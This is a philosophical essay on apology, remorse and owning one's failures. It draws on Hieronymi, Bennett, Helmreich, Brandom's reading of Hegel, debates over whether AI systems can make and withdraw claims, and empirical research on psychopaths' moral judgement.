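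Tom can't meet seven of the twelve conditions until he addresses Ruth. But few of the apologies people accept every day would meet all twelve, and Ruth could reasonably accept much less. The list makes most sense as an ideal. As Helmreich notes, Smith sets out what a complete apology conveys and doesn't try to explain how apologies repair anything. The ideal includes emotion, but it doesn't follow that an apology without emotion is no apology, still less that people who never give the ideal kind aren't members of the practice.

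### Withdrawing a threat

We can see what an ordinary apology would do for Ruth by asking why she might resent Tom and what would make it reasonable to stop. She could stop by deciding that the flight didn't matter, that nobody can expect better of Tom, or that other people may waste her time. Each of these gives up something she has good reason to insist on, and deciding that nobody can expect better of Tom would also come close to treating him as an object to be managed. In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) looks for a way to forgive without making any of these concessions.

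Her solution is to treat a past wrong as a continuing threat. As long as nothing marks Tom's conduct as a wrong, it implies that people may treat Ruth this way, and her resentment is a protest against that implication. If Tom renounces what he did, he no longer backs the implication, and Ruth has nothing left to protest against. She can then forgive him while still thinking that he wronged her and should have known better, and that she deserved better.

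Hieronymi allows that other things, including restitution, can also mark an act as a wrong, so Tom's £180 counts for something, though it may not be enough. If a newspaper prints a falsehood about someone, quietly pays her damages and never repeats it, the original story still stands, because paying to end a dispute is different from printing a correction. Tom's payment could likewise be only a way to end the dispute. To remove that doubt, he would have to tell Ruth that he renounces what he did, and mean it. That requires a change in what he is prepared to stand by. It doesn't obviously require him to feel remorse, though he would have a harder time convincing her if he felt nothing.

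Martin's *Owning Up and Lowering Down* (2010) focuses on Tom's commitment to Ruth, which was too weak to make him leave a party. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Martin argues that a victim has reason to stop resenting this inadequate commitment only if she knows that the offender understands it was inadequate. Years of kept promises show that Tom's commitment is strong now, but not that he thinks it was too weak then, since he might believe that anyone would have stayed at that party. He still hasn't admitted that it was too weak or reaffirmed the commitment he should have had all along. Martin says that apologies typically include a statement of regret, but her explanation relies on the commitment and Ruth's knowledge of it.

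Helmreich objects to the idea that apologies work as pledges to reform, because people can apologise sincerely to a dying friend even though no promise about their future conduct will make any difference to that friend. The objection has less force against Martin, since someone can reaffirm a commitment to a dying friend without predicting anything.

### Whether conduct could convey the same

An obvious objection is that Ruth already knows whatever Tom might tell her. His sister has told her about his remorse, and his record shows that he has changed. If anything, the record is better evidence than an apology, since saying sorry is much easier than being reliable for years. An apology would then be a ceremony that adds nothing, and Ruth's dissatisfaction would be a habit left over from childhood.

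Bennett accepts the first half of this objection and uses it against the view that apologies work by reassuring the victim. Ruth is fully reassured and still waiting for an apology, so she can't be waiting for reassurance. He adds that evidence comes in degrees, and that how much of it people need depends on who they are and what the offender is like. But the elements of a full apology are much the same for everybody, and people expect it to settle something all at once. A defender might reply that a culture has agreed on a convenient shorthand for remorse, but Bennett asks why using the shorthand would be good evidence of remorse, when it may show only a willingness to signal it.

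Helmreich makes the same point with a case that can be adapted to the airport example. Suppose Ruth finally questions Tom, and he answers openly and truthfully that he stayed at the party on purpose, that this was wrong, that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he won't do it again. He has now told her nearly everything an apology is supposed to convey, but he still hasn't apologised. Helmreich attributes this partly to passivity, because Tom has only answered her questions.

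In this interview, Ruth demanded that Tom answer for what he did, and he admitted that he was at fault without making excuses. He therefore took responsibility without apologising, which counts against the claim that members of a normative practice must actually apologise, but not against the claim that they must be able to.

If conduct could replace an apology, we would expect people to respond to signs of remorse even when nobody says sorry. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2011) tested this with four- and five-year-olds in *Young Children's Responses to Guilt Displays*. In their first study, the children watched videos of two people who each wronged someone else. One displayed guilt without explicitly apologising, and the other displayed none. The researchers asked the children which person the victim would be madder at, which the victim would prefer, which was meaner, and which they would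 rather interact with themselves. The children also divided resources between the two.

The five-year-olds expected the victim to be madder at the unremorseful person and to prefer the remorseful one. They also preferred the remorseful person themselves, judged the unremorseful person to be meaner, and gave the remorseful person more resources. The four-year-olds drew none of these inferences and divided the resources equally. In a second study, one of the wrongdoers explicitly apologised, and the four-year-olds drew the appropriate inferences. Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, points out that adults prompt children to apologise from an early age, so younger children may be reacting to a word they have learned to expect.

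This gives the objection some support, because the five-year-olds didn't need to hear "sorry", but it doesn't show that they were responding to a feeling. According to Vaish, the remorseful person said, "I did not mean to do that. It's my fault." The first sentence is an excuse and the second admits fault, and the children may have been responding to either. Neither video showed anyone who, like Tom, repaired the damage without saying anything.

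Another experiment Vaish reviews comes closer to silent repair, though from the offender's side. The researchers used pupil size to measure arousal in three-year-olds. When the children had damaged something themselves, their arousal fell if they could repair it but stayed high if somebody else did. When they hadn't caused the damage, it made no difference who repaired it. So even very young offenders seem to want more than to see the damage repaired. Vaish interprets this as a wish to mend the relationship and show commitment to it. That may well be why Tom transferred the £180, but we can't tell from the experiment whether Ruth would see the transfer that way.

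### Breaking a promise at cost price

The objection is strongest if an apology is a way of conveying something, but Helmreich thinks it is mainly a way of treating the victim. If one person wrongs another and then carries on as before, he acts towards her as though the wrong was acceptable, whatever he privately thinks. Helmreich asks us to picture two people talking in a café. One suddenly shouts abuse at the waiter, and the other resumes the conversation where it left off. The second person may be appalled, but he is acting as though the abuse was fine.

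Helmreich argues that Tom doesn't avoid this by paying Ruth £180. If it were acceptable to break a promise and then cover the cost, a person might well do exactly what Tom does. So his actions can't show that he rejects the whole package of breaking promises and covering the cost. The same is true of any other compensation, however generous.

An apology avoids the problem because the person apologising presents the compensation as inadequate. Someone who breaks a priceless heirloom may offer the owner what money he has. He asks her to accept it as less than he owes, rather than as the price of the heirloom, and only she can release him from the rest. When Tom apologises, he likewise offers Ruth whatever he has done to make amends, including the apology itself, as less than the lift to the airport she was entitled to.

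Helmreich calls this taking a stance. A person has a stance if he accepts some claim about what is valuable or owed, acts or is disposed to act accordingly, and does so because of that claim. Tom's claim would be that he wronged Ruth and owes her more than he can repay. By taking the stance openly, he would also give her a right to hold him to it. If he had apologised and years later told the airport story at dinner to get a laugh, Ruth could say, "But you apologised." Since he hasn't apologised, she could object that the story is hurtful, but he wouldn't be going back on anything he had said to her.

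On Helmreich's account, an apology needs a commitment and a public act. It doesn't need a feeling at the moment of speaking, though he thinks people can hardly apologize without one. Accepting that one has wronged a friend involves caring about it, and it is painful to care about something one can no longer undo. He treats this pain as how people experience the commitment, not as part of what makes something an apology, and he suggests that countries and corporations may differ in this respect.

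The argument about X and Y is convincing when all we know is that somebody paid. It is less convincing about Tom, who has also kept every promise since. Anyone who thought he could break promises as long as he paid for the loss would presumably do it again when the next good party came along. Helmreich could reply that Tom's record concerns promises in general, whereas Ruth's complaint is about how he treats her with regard to that one morning. This seems right, but it requires only that Tom direct something at Ruth, which needn't be a form of words. Helmreich accepts a plea for forgiveness as a substitute for an apology.

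Suppose Tom had brought the £180 to Ruth's flat in cash, put it on the table without being able to look at her, and stood there until she told him to sit down. He would have acknowledged the wrong, shown that he knew the money wasn't enough, and let her decide what happened next, which is an apology or close to one. So the objection is right that conduct can serve as an apology, but only if the offender addresses it to the person he wronged, which a bank transfer and a good record don't do.

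### Changing what Ruth has reason to do

Tom's lowered eyes would matter a great deal on some theories. Jeffrie Murphy and Luc Bovens both hold that a wrongdoer places himself above his victim and restores the balance by humbling himself. Helmreich's counterexample is a student who promises his teacher that he will criticise her manuscript harshly, but then admires her too much to mention what looks like a glaring error. He has wronged her by being too deferential, and bowing to her would only be more deference. Bennett, following Jean Hampton, also rejects Murphy and Bovens's starting point, because he denies that being wronged lowers anyone's moral status.

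Bennett explains the humility differently. When people blame a wrongdoer, they often keep their distance from him and withdraw some of the goodwill they would normally show. Bennett thinks this behaviour expresses something and isn't just a symptom of anger. A man who throws up his hands when a shape looms out of a dark alley betrays his fear, but he is only trying to protect himself. Someone who kneels in church expresses reverence, because the posture itself reflects the thought of a much greater being. Keeping one's distance from a wrongdoer similarly reflects the thought that he has done something that members of the community should regard as ruled out. When the wrongdoer apologises, he takes the same attitude to himself, and he is humble because he has withdrawn some of the consideration he would normally give himself.

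On Bennett's account, an apology of this kind changes other people's reasons in two ways. It allows them to resume normal relations with the offender without moral compromise. It also gives the victim a special authority to call him to account for whether he really changes, so that for a time he is on probation. Ruth has no more of this authority over Tom than she had when he broke the promise, and she makes a small moral compromise if she treats the matter as closed. This is how Bennett explains her unease about a friend she trusts.

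Bennett requires felt remorse for only one of these changes. He denies that an apology without remorse can make it right for others to resume normal relations with the wrongdoer. But he suggests in a footnote that someone who apologises grudgingly may still give the victim the authority to call him to account. On this view, if Tom apologised grudgingly and felt no remorse, Ruth could call him to account, but it wouldn't yet be right for her to resume normal relations with him. So remorse may not be needed for the change that has most to do with accountability.

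Bennett presents the account as a sketch, and its weakest step is the claim that a fitting gesture really changes what people have reason to do. He suggests that a community might come to treat the gesture as having this power, and that it would want the gesture to match the gravity of the wrong. This plausibly explains how people came to expect remorse, but a community could presumably give the same power to a frank acknowledgement without any remorse. Its members might find this cold, and Bennett would probably say that they weren't doing justice to serious wrongs, but they would still have a practice in which they answered to one another.

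Although Bennett asks more of an apology than Goffman or Helmreich does, he doesn't make it a condition of membership. His account of blame, which also underlies his theory of punishment, implies that Tom never left the community, although Bennett describes apologising as a return to it. He writes that wrongdoers are "still within the community, fully subject to its norms", and that expelling them would be the wrong symbol. Like resentment on Strawson's account, withdrawing recognition from a wrongdoer is a way of treating him as a member. Ruth can wait for an apology only because she already regards Tom as owing her one.

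## Hegel's confession scene and Brandom's reading of it

Theories of apology usually begin with people who already share a practice, as Tom and Ruth do. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, makes a more ambitious argument, drawn from G. W. F. Hegel. He thinks that anyone who makes claims or acts on reasons is already committed, knowingly or not, to admitting their own failures and forgiving those of others. If he is right, admitting failures is part of what makes a practice normative, and an agent that could never do so might have no place in one.

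### The agent and the judge

The argument starts from the scene that ends the discussion of conscience in Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *Phenomenology of Spirit*. The scene has two unnamed characters. One acts on his own conviction and declares that he has done his duty. The other does not act, but judges the first by a standard of duty that is supposed to hold for everyone.

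Suppose a councillor called Vera gets a library built in the district that elects her, and says she was only doing her duty to the town's children. Her colleague Karl, who has never got anything built, says she did it for votes. In Hegel's terms, Karl thinks Vera is evil because her private aims don't match her duty, and a hypocrite because she claims they do.

Neither Vera nor Karl can win by insisting on their own view. If Vera replies that she follows her own conscience whatever anyone thinks, she concedes that her law is private. Hegel says that anyone who treats others according to a private law in effect tells them that he is wronging them. But when Karl condemns her, he appeals to an idea of duty that she doesn't accept, so his law looks private too.

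Karl is also a hypocrite, though he doesn't see it, because he wants people to take his fine sentiments for good deeds. And his way of judging would condemn anybody, because every act gives something to the person who does it, so a hostile observer can always put it down to ambition, love of fame or the pleasure of feeling virtuous. Hegel cites the saying that no man is a hero to his valet, and says the reason lies with the valet, who deals with the hero only as someone who eats, drinks and dresses.

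Vera eventually sees that Karl is like her. She admits that she wanted the votes, and expects him to admit something similar. Hegel denies that her confession involves "abasement or humiliation", since she makes it only because of what she and Karl have in common. Karl says nothing. Hegel calls this the "hard heart", and it puts Karl in the wrong. He won't accept that Vera has disowned her fault by confessing it in words, although his own goodness consists only of words. Hegel predicts that someone who can't give up this isolation will go mad and waste away.

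In the end the judge's hard heart breaks. According to Stern's *In the Spirit of Hegel?* (2021), each character comes to see the other in the same light, and they seem to achieve mutual recognition. The judge forgives, and Hegel declares that the wounds of the spirit heal without leaving scars.

Vera acknowledges the fault as hers and disowns it, so her confession has both elements of an apology. But she confesses to her judge, and the scene has no victim. The English translation once calls the confessor a "penitent", but her likeness to Karl moves her to speak, and Hegel doesn't mention any pain at having wronged someone. The scene is about owning a failure, and it would work equally well without apology or remorse.

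Karl's silence does not put him outside the practice either. It cuts him off from Vera, but she thinks he is wrong to stay silent, so she is still holding him to a norm. If admitting failures is a condition of membership, the reason must be more basic than the damage a refusal does to a relationship. Brandom looks for that reason in the way people use language.

### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, and becomes responsible for justifying it if asked. She is entitled to the claim if she has adequate grounds.

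Two claims are incompatible if nobody can be entitled to both. Brandom (2020), in *Précis of A Spirit of Trust*, gives the example of someone who takes an animal to be both a rodent and a reptile. No animal can be both, but a person can be committed to its being both, though she can't be entitled to it. Similarly, someone who calls an animal a reptile is committed to its being a vertebrate, even if she denies that it is one.

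Suppose Anna tells Ben in the afternoon that the last train leaves at 11.40. In the evening, after looking at a timetable, she tells him that it leaves at 11.10. Ben's score might run like this:

| What Anna says | Her commitments | Her entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| "The last train leaves at 11.40." | The last train is at 11.40; there is a train after 11.30; the last train is before midnight | Ben assumes she has grounds for all three |
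| "The last train leaves at 11.10." | All of these, and the last train is at 11.10 | She can't be entitled to both times |
| "Scrap what I said earlier. It's 11.10." | The last train is at 11.10; the last train is before midnight | Both, because of the timetable |

When Anna withdraws the first time she gave, she also loses the commitment to a train after 11.30, which depended on it. She keeps the commitment to a last train before midnight, because that follows from either time. She could have repaired her claims instead of withdrawing one, for example by explaining that the last train leaves at 11.40 on Saturdays and at 11.10 on other days. Brandom says that people who find they have incompatible commitments must refine some and give up others.

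Anna has taken responsibility for an error without apologising. By saying "scrap what I said earlier", she treats the earlier claim as hers and as one that she and Ben may no longer rely on. If he asks why she said 11.40, she must either give her grounds or admit that she had none. Saying "sorry" might be polite, but it wouldn't change her commitments or entitlements.

She can't do all of this in private. Ben keeps his own score, and if Anna changes her mind without telling him, he can go on holding her to 11.40. For Brandom, commitments exist only in people's practice of attributing them to one another and acknowledging their own. He compares this to chess, where a man may think he is a good player, but whether he counts as one depends on the people he himself regards as good players. So an agent that silently corrects itself may improve its own beliefs without changing anyone else's score.

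The model also gives a reason to think that members must be able to own errors. If a faulty display board at the station showed 11.40 and then 11.10, Ben would report the fault and look for a timetable. He wouldn't think that the board had contradicted itself and ought to choose. If Anna likewise never took either of her two remarks to count against the other, Ben would have little reason to credit her with commitments at all. On Brandom's account, a speaker can't make claims without a minimal capacity to own a failure. She must be able to recognise that two of her claims conflict and give something up as a result.

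Broken promises are harder to fit into the model. Brandom treats actions as commitments too, so Tom's staying at the party was incompatible with his promise to Ruth. But he can't put things right the next morning by withdrawing the promise, as Anna withdrew her claim about the train time. There was nothing wrong with the promise, and taking it back would only add to the offence. Nor can he undo having stayed. He can acknowledge that he was bound to leave and had no entitlement to stay, but the failure remains on the score. That may be partly why a broken promise seems to call for an apology when an ordinary false statement often doesn't.

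### What forgiveness adds

Scorekeeping lets people see that two claims conflict, but not whether the norms they use to keep score are any good. *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Brandom's book on Hegel, tries to explain how people can judge those norms. According to Houlgate's review, Brandom thinks that people justify a norm by looking back over the errors that led to it and reconstructing them as steps in its gradual discovery. They come to see the norm as having governed what they did all along, even though nobody had managed to state it.

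Brandom's model is common law, where judges make law by deciding cases but must justify each decision by precedent. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and an early judge fines a cyclist because a bicycle has wheels. Years later, another judge must rule on a pram, which also has wheels. She decides that the ban covers anything that could injure people by moving fast along the paths. She can present this as the point of the ban all along and credit the first judge with partly seeing it, since he did pick out something dangerous.

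In Brandom's terms, she forgives the earlier judge by finding a use for his mistake. She also confesses if she admits that her own rule may fail when somebody arrives on a mobility scooter, and that she will then depend on later judges to be as generous to her. Brandom adapts the Lord's Prayer: "Forgive us our trespasses, as we forgive those who trespass before ..." People who confess and forgive in this way, and rely on one another to do so, form a community of trust. Brandom sees this as the fully developed form of mutual recognition, in which everyone has authority over the others and is answerable to them.

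Brandom's case differs greatly from Tom and Ruth's, since the first judge may be dead and neither judge has to feel anything or apologize. Ruth might also be annoyed if told that Tom's night at the party had helped clarify what promises require. On Hieronymi's account, she can forgive Tom without finding anything of value in what he did, but Brandom's forgiver has to look for some contribution that the failure made. Brandom's account seems better suited to mistakes in applying a rule than to plain betrayals of a rule that everybody understood.

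### Having norms and having them in the best form

Brandom makes two claims about confession and forgiveness. The first is that nobody could have norms without them. The second is that they belong to the best form a community with norms could take. Only the first would make them necessary for membership.

The first has some support. In the *Précis*, Brandom describes a commitment to forgiveness, and a trust in it, as "always-already implicit" in people's use of concepts. Houlgate quotes him as saying that recognisably moral norms can be derived from what discourse in general presupposes. But Brandom places communities that openly confess and forgive in a future third age, when confession and forgiveness first become the explicit form of recognition. It follows a traditional age, when people took norms to be simply part of the world, and a modern age, when they realised that they had made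 the norms themselves and began to doubt that such norms could bind them.

People in the modern age nevertheless make claims, break promises and hold one another to account. If they already have norms, and the age of confession is still to come, then open confession can't be a condition of having norms. Having norms requires only an implicit commitment to confess, which people can have without honouring it or knowing about it. A speaker who calls an animal a reptile but denies that it is a vertebrate is still committed to its being one. By the same reasoning, a speaker who never admits an error is still committed to admitting errors, and others can hold her to that.

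So the text supports the claim that owning failures is a norm for every member and, through the scorekeeping model, the claim that every member must have at least a minimal capacity to do it. Neither claim requires remorse. The text doesn't support the claim that members who refuse to own their failures lose their membership. Karl is bound by the norm throughout his silence. Full confession and forgiveness belong to the best form of a practice.

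Several critics doubt that Brandom has understood Hegel's scene. Brandom reports that Slavoj Žižek, who reads Hegel as a philosopher of conflict and failure, finds the emphasis on forgiveness naive and utopian. Brandom replies that conflict and forgiveness are two halves of one process. People can expect any set of concepts, however carefully repaired, to lead them eventually into incompatible commitments, but they can look back on each repair as progress. This reply especially supports the more modest claim. If people never stop making errors, a practice will always need members who can admit them, whether or not an age of trust ever comes.

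Houlgate objects that forgiveness in Hegel has little to do with reconstructing the past. The judge lets go of his judgemental stance towards another person and so becomes that person's equal, without finding a use for what the other did. In Hegel's philosophy of religion, too, forgiveness separates the person from the deed, which people still remember but no longer hold against him. Houlgate also argues that Hegel regarded trust and forgiveness as parts of modern life and that Hegel warned philosophers against trying to be edifying.

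Brandom defends his emphasis by pointing out that Hegel looks back over the journey at the end of the book, and that the line about wounds that leave no scars fits this theme. Houlgate's reading of the confession scene seems closer to the text, since Karl doesn't reinterpret the library when he relents. But it wouldn't make confession any more necessary for having norms. Houlgate says that forgiveness belongs to a "truly ethical community", which is again a claim about a good way of living together.

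Stern further objects that when the judge realises he is a sinner too, he loses the authority to forgive as well as the authority to blame. Stern thinks this explains why Hegel's next chapter is about religion, where forgiveness can come from a higher authority. If he is right about people as well as about Hegel, nobody has the authority to hold anyone to account at the end of the scene.

Brandom's scorekeepers have an answer, because their authority doesn't depend on being faultless. Ben can point out that Anna has given him two different times for a train even if he gets train times wrong himself. He has the standing to do so because they recognise each other as able to make and assess claims. The answer works less well for blame, since people resent criticism from someone with the same fault, but holding someone to a claim doesn't require blaming her. Stern allows that the real test of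 Brandom's reconstruction may be whether it solves the problems Brandom uses it for, not whether Hegel would have agreed.

John Russon's objection bears most directly on membership. In *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, he argues that Brandom neglects a kind of freedom that goes beyond recognition. He says that if everything depends on recognition, universal freedom remains a dream, because the people who actually recognise one another never include everybody. Brandom agrees that actual communities leave agents out, but he says that anyone who makes judgements and acts on intentions has implicitly committed themselves to treating everyone else who does so as a member. People can therefore be wrong, by their own standards, about whom they leave out.

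### Whether a machine can have a score

If members must be able to withdraw their claims, it matters whether an AI system can make any. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's account to argue that it can't. Asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. Most people who write about AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If they are right, machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.

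Brandom gives the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so a listener has no commitment to hold it to. Brandom makes a similar point about a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that he should grab his favourite toy and run.

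Sparrow and Flenady think that an AI system's output can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it. If the output turns out to be false, having relied on the machine may excuse the person who vouched for it, but doesn't justify the claim. Suppose an AI system gives Ben 11.40 as the time of the last train and then sends a correction. On their view, the system hasn't withdrawn a claim, because it never made one. Any withdrawal has to come from whoever vouches for the service.

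Sparrow and Flenady do appeal to remorse to explain why machines can't be responsible. In their view, we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse, and of ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. We rely on people's faces and tones of voice to tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences. They argue that without an expressive body, there could be no difference between real and apparent remorse. Their condition is only that remorse be conceivable, so a responsible agent need not feel remorse, or even be able to. One might object that people recognise remorse in letters, though Sparrow and Flenady could reply that letters come from people whose faces we know how to read.

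As they say, their main argument doesn't need this condition. Anyone who denies for some other reason that machines can be responsible should reach the same conclusion about testimony. But without the condition, they are assuming that machines can't be responsible, which a defender of machine membership would dispute. They give this assumption some independent support when they note that ChatGPT could sometimes say what follows from a thing's being red, but couldn't stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument now depends on whether a machine can be responsible for not stopping.

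Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, tries to settle the matter without asking what machines can do. He argues that when a person talks to a language model, the person does all the scorekeeping. Only people decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. A more capable model would make this easier to forget but wouldn't change it. People can judge an output to be wrong, but the error isn't the model's own mistake, because the model has undertaken no commitment. On this view, an assistant that says "Yes, I missed the allergy" is no closer to membership than one that silently fixes the menu, because neither has a failure of its own to admit.

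This rests on the idea that membership is a position and not a capacity. Fenoglio says that having a commitment means standing in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlements. No test of behaviour could establish that you hold such a position. He discusses experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some accuracy, and argues that an accurate report isn't yet a commitment that anyone can hold the model to.

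Other philosophers think the right capacities can be enough. Fenoglio cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 that an artificial system could be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough to give it the relevant abilities. The account of commitment as meta-reflection also fits this view, since it makes commitment depend on how a system adapts when its limits change.

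Fenoglio is right that some kinds of standing don't follow from ability. A spectator may know the rules of football better than the referee and still can't award a penalty. But membership in a practice of giving reasons doesn't seem wholly like that. Suppose a newcomer to a town makes sensible claims, gives her grounds and withdraws her errors, but the townspeople refuse to take her seriously. If membership were only a position that others confer, their refusal would mean she wasn't a member, and they couldn't be mistaken about her. Brandom's reply to Russon explains why they are mistaken. They use concepts themselves, which commits them to recognising anyone else who does. On this view, her abilities give her a claim to the position, even though they don't amount to having it.

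Fenoglio could answer that the newcomer already belongs to human practices elsewhere, while a language model belongs to none. But children don't start with a position of their own either. Brandom says they become subjects of norms by growing up in a community of speakers. Adults question and correct them long before they can answer properly, and most eventually learn to. Position and capacity develop together, and it is hard to say which comes first.

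Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in practices of mutual assessment. He rules out only that a machine could earn such a place by its abilities alone. If people ever had to decide whether to offer a machine a place, they would need to consider whether it could recognize that two of its claims conflicted, openly withdraw one, and answer when asked why it had made the claim.

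## The psychopath, who judges without remorse

Leon borrows £2,000 from his elderly neighbour, Mrs Hall, by falsely telling her he will use it to mend a roof. When her daughter confronts him, he readily agrees that it is wrong to cheat an old woman out of her savings. He is annoyed at being found out but feels nothing else about it, and a few months later he does the same to somebody else.

Brandom's scorekeepers could easily treat Leon as a player. But many people would call him a psychopath and hesitate to call him a member of the moral community. If he lacks only remorse, their hesitation is some evidence that membership requires it. Psychologists disagree about whether real psychopaths lack only remorse.

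### What the diagnosis includes

The modern idea of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, Cleckley's central criteria were extreme egocentricity, an inability to love, deceitfulness, and a lack of remorse or shame. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare later developed the Psychopathy Checklist, and its revised version (the PCL-R) is now the standard assessment tool. A clinician interviews the person, reads their records and scores twenty items from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 40. North American researchers usually treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, while some European studies use a lower threshold.

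One of the twenty items is a lack of remorse or guilt, so people with high scores tend to show little remorse partly because of how the scoring works. Other items cover callousness, lying, impulsivity, irresponsibility and a failure to accept responsibility for one's actions. The last of these is close to an inability to own a failure. So if someone with a high score seems not to be a member of the moral community, we can't tell from the diagnosis whether the missing remorse is the reason.

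The diagnosis doesn't even guarantee that remorse is missing. Someone who scored 0 on the remorse item could still score up to 38 on the other nineteen, well above any threshold in use. The clinician also has to judge remorse from what a person says and does, and a prisoner may have good reasons to display or hide it.

### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

The claim that psychopaths don't really understand morality owes much to one small experiment, which used a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel had designed for children. By the age of about four, most children say that if the teacher allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting someone would still be wrong. Turiel took these answers to show that children regard the rule against hitting as moral and the rule against talking as a convention.

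In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of normal intelligence and in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopathic offenders responded the same way to both kinds of rule. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths use moral words without having the usual concepts.

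The psychopaths' answers fit this conclusion less well than they seem to. Someone who thought that all rules were mere conventions should say that hitting would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair's psychopaths tended to say instead that even talking in class would be wrong with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the same answers could equally show that they regarded every rule as moral.

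The task may also be measuring how serious people think an offence is. David Shoemaker, a philosopher who works on responsibility, cites a study that matched the two kinds of offence for how serious children thought they were. With seriousness matched, ordinary children no longer told them apart in the expected way. If so, Blair's offenders may have differed from the others in how serious they said the offences were, rather than in whether they grasped what morality is.

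In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to identify which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were of this kind, so that condemning everything would not make a prisoner look law-abiding. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although intelligence and some of the narrower psychopathy scores did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, not that psychopaths can know it.

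Levy thinks the new design changed the question, because it asked prisoners what people in general would call wrong instead of what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can answer that question about a community whose morality she rejects. Telling prisoners how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier for intelligent prisoners, and Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. Prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did tend to perform worse. The results are therefore compatible with a psychopath who has learned what other people call "wrong" but doesn't believe any of it is wrong.

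A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking some people for their own view and others for society's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked American workers these questions about moral dilemmas. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, they should affect the answers to both questions equally. The results suggested that people high in these traits differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. However, the participants were volunteers with varying levels of these traits, not diagnosed offenders.

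### Judging a dilemma

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one dilemma, they can flip a switch to divert it towards one person, and in the other, they can push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are much more willing to flip the switch. If emotion is what makes people reluctant to push, those with blunted emotions should push more readily.

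Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no convictions. Seven dilemmas were impersonal, like the switch, and fourteen were personal, like the footbridge. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal ones and did not differ significantly on either kind. The psychopathic offenders did seem less emotional, since a stressful task significantly raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in both other groups but not in theirs.

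Cima and colleagues tested only 14 psychopathic offenders, so their study could easily have missed a moderate difference. At least one of its figures must also be wrong, because a group whose members all scored at least 26 on the checklist can't have a mean of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6. The men were asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right, and *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that answers to these two questions can differ. Cima and colleagues inferred that psychopaths don't care because the men gave normal answers despite their crimes, but the study didn't measure how much anyone cared.

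*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants, which helps with the problem of small samples. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in decisions and 1% of the variation in reasoning. The larger figure needs care because Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual response, though utilitarians think it is correct.

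Narrative reviews reach similar conclusions. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2013) reviewed studies using six different tests and concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement seem subtle, much more so than their behaviour would suggest. Larsen (2025) goes further in the introduction to his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, saying that people with the diagnosis don't reliably lack empathy or impulse control either, and that research has never supported the common claims about them.

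There is some evidence on the other side. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In its community sample, psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing others distress. Leon would pass a test on the principle that cheating is wrong, but he might do badly if asked how bad it was to frighten Mrs Hall. This is a specific weakness, however, and does not support the older picture of people who are blind to morality as a whole.

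### Regret that doesn't change the next choice

A person might judge well and still be unable to use that judgement. Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues found something like this for regret in *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (2016). They gave a gambling task to 62 men, some of whom scored high on measures of psychopathy. Each man chose one of two wheels, saw what he won or lost, and then saw what the other wheel would have paid. He rated how he felt, from very disappointed to very pleased.

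Men with high psychopathy scores felt about as much regret as the others when they learned that they had missed out. But a person who wants to avoid regret will avoid a wheel whose bad result would be much worse than the other wheel's good one, and the men with high scores did this less, although they had the information they needed to foresee the regret. In the Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), one of the researchers called this "almost like a blindness to future regret".

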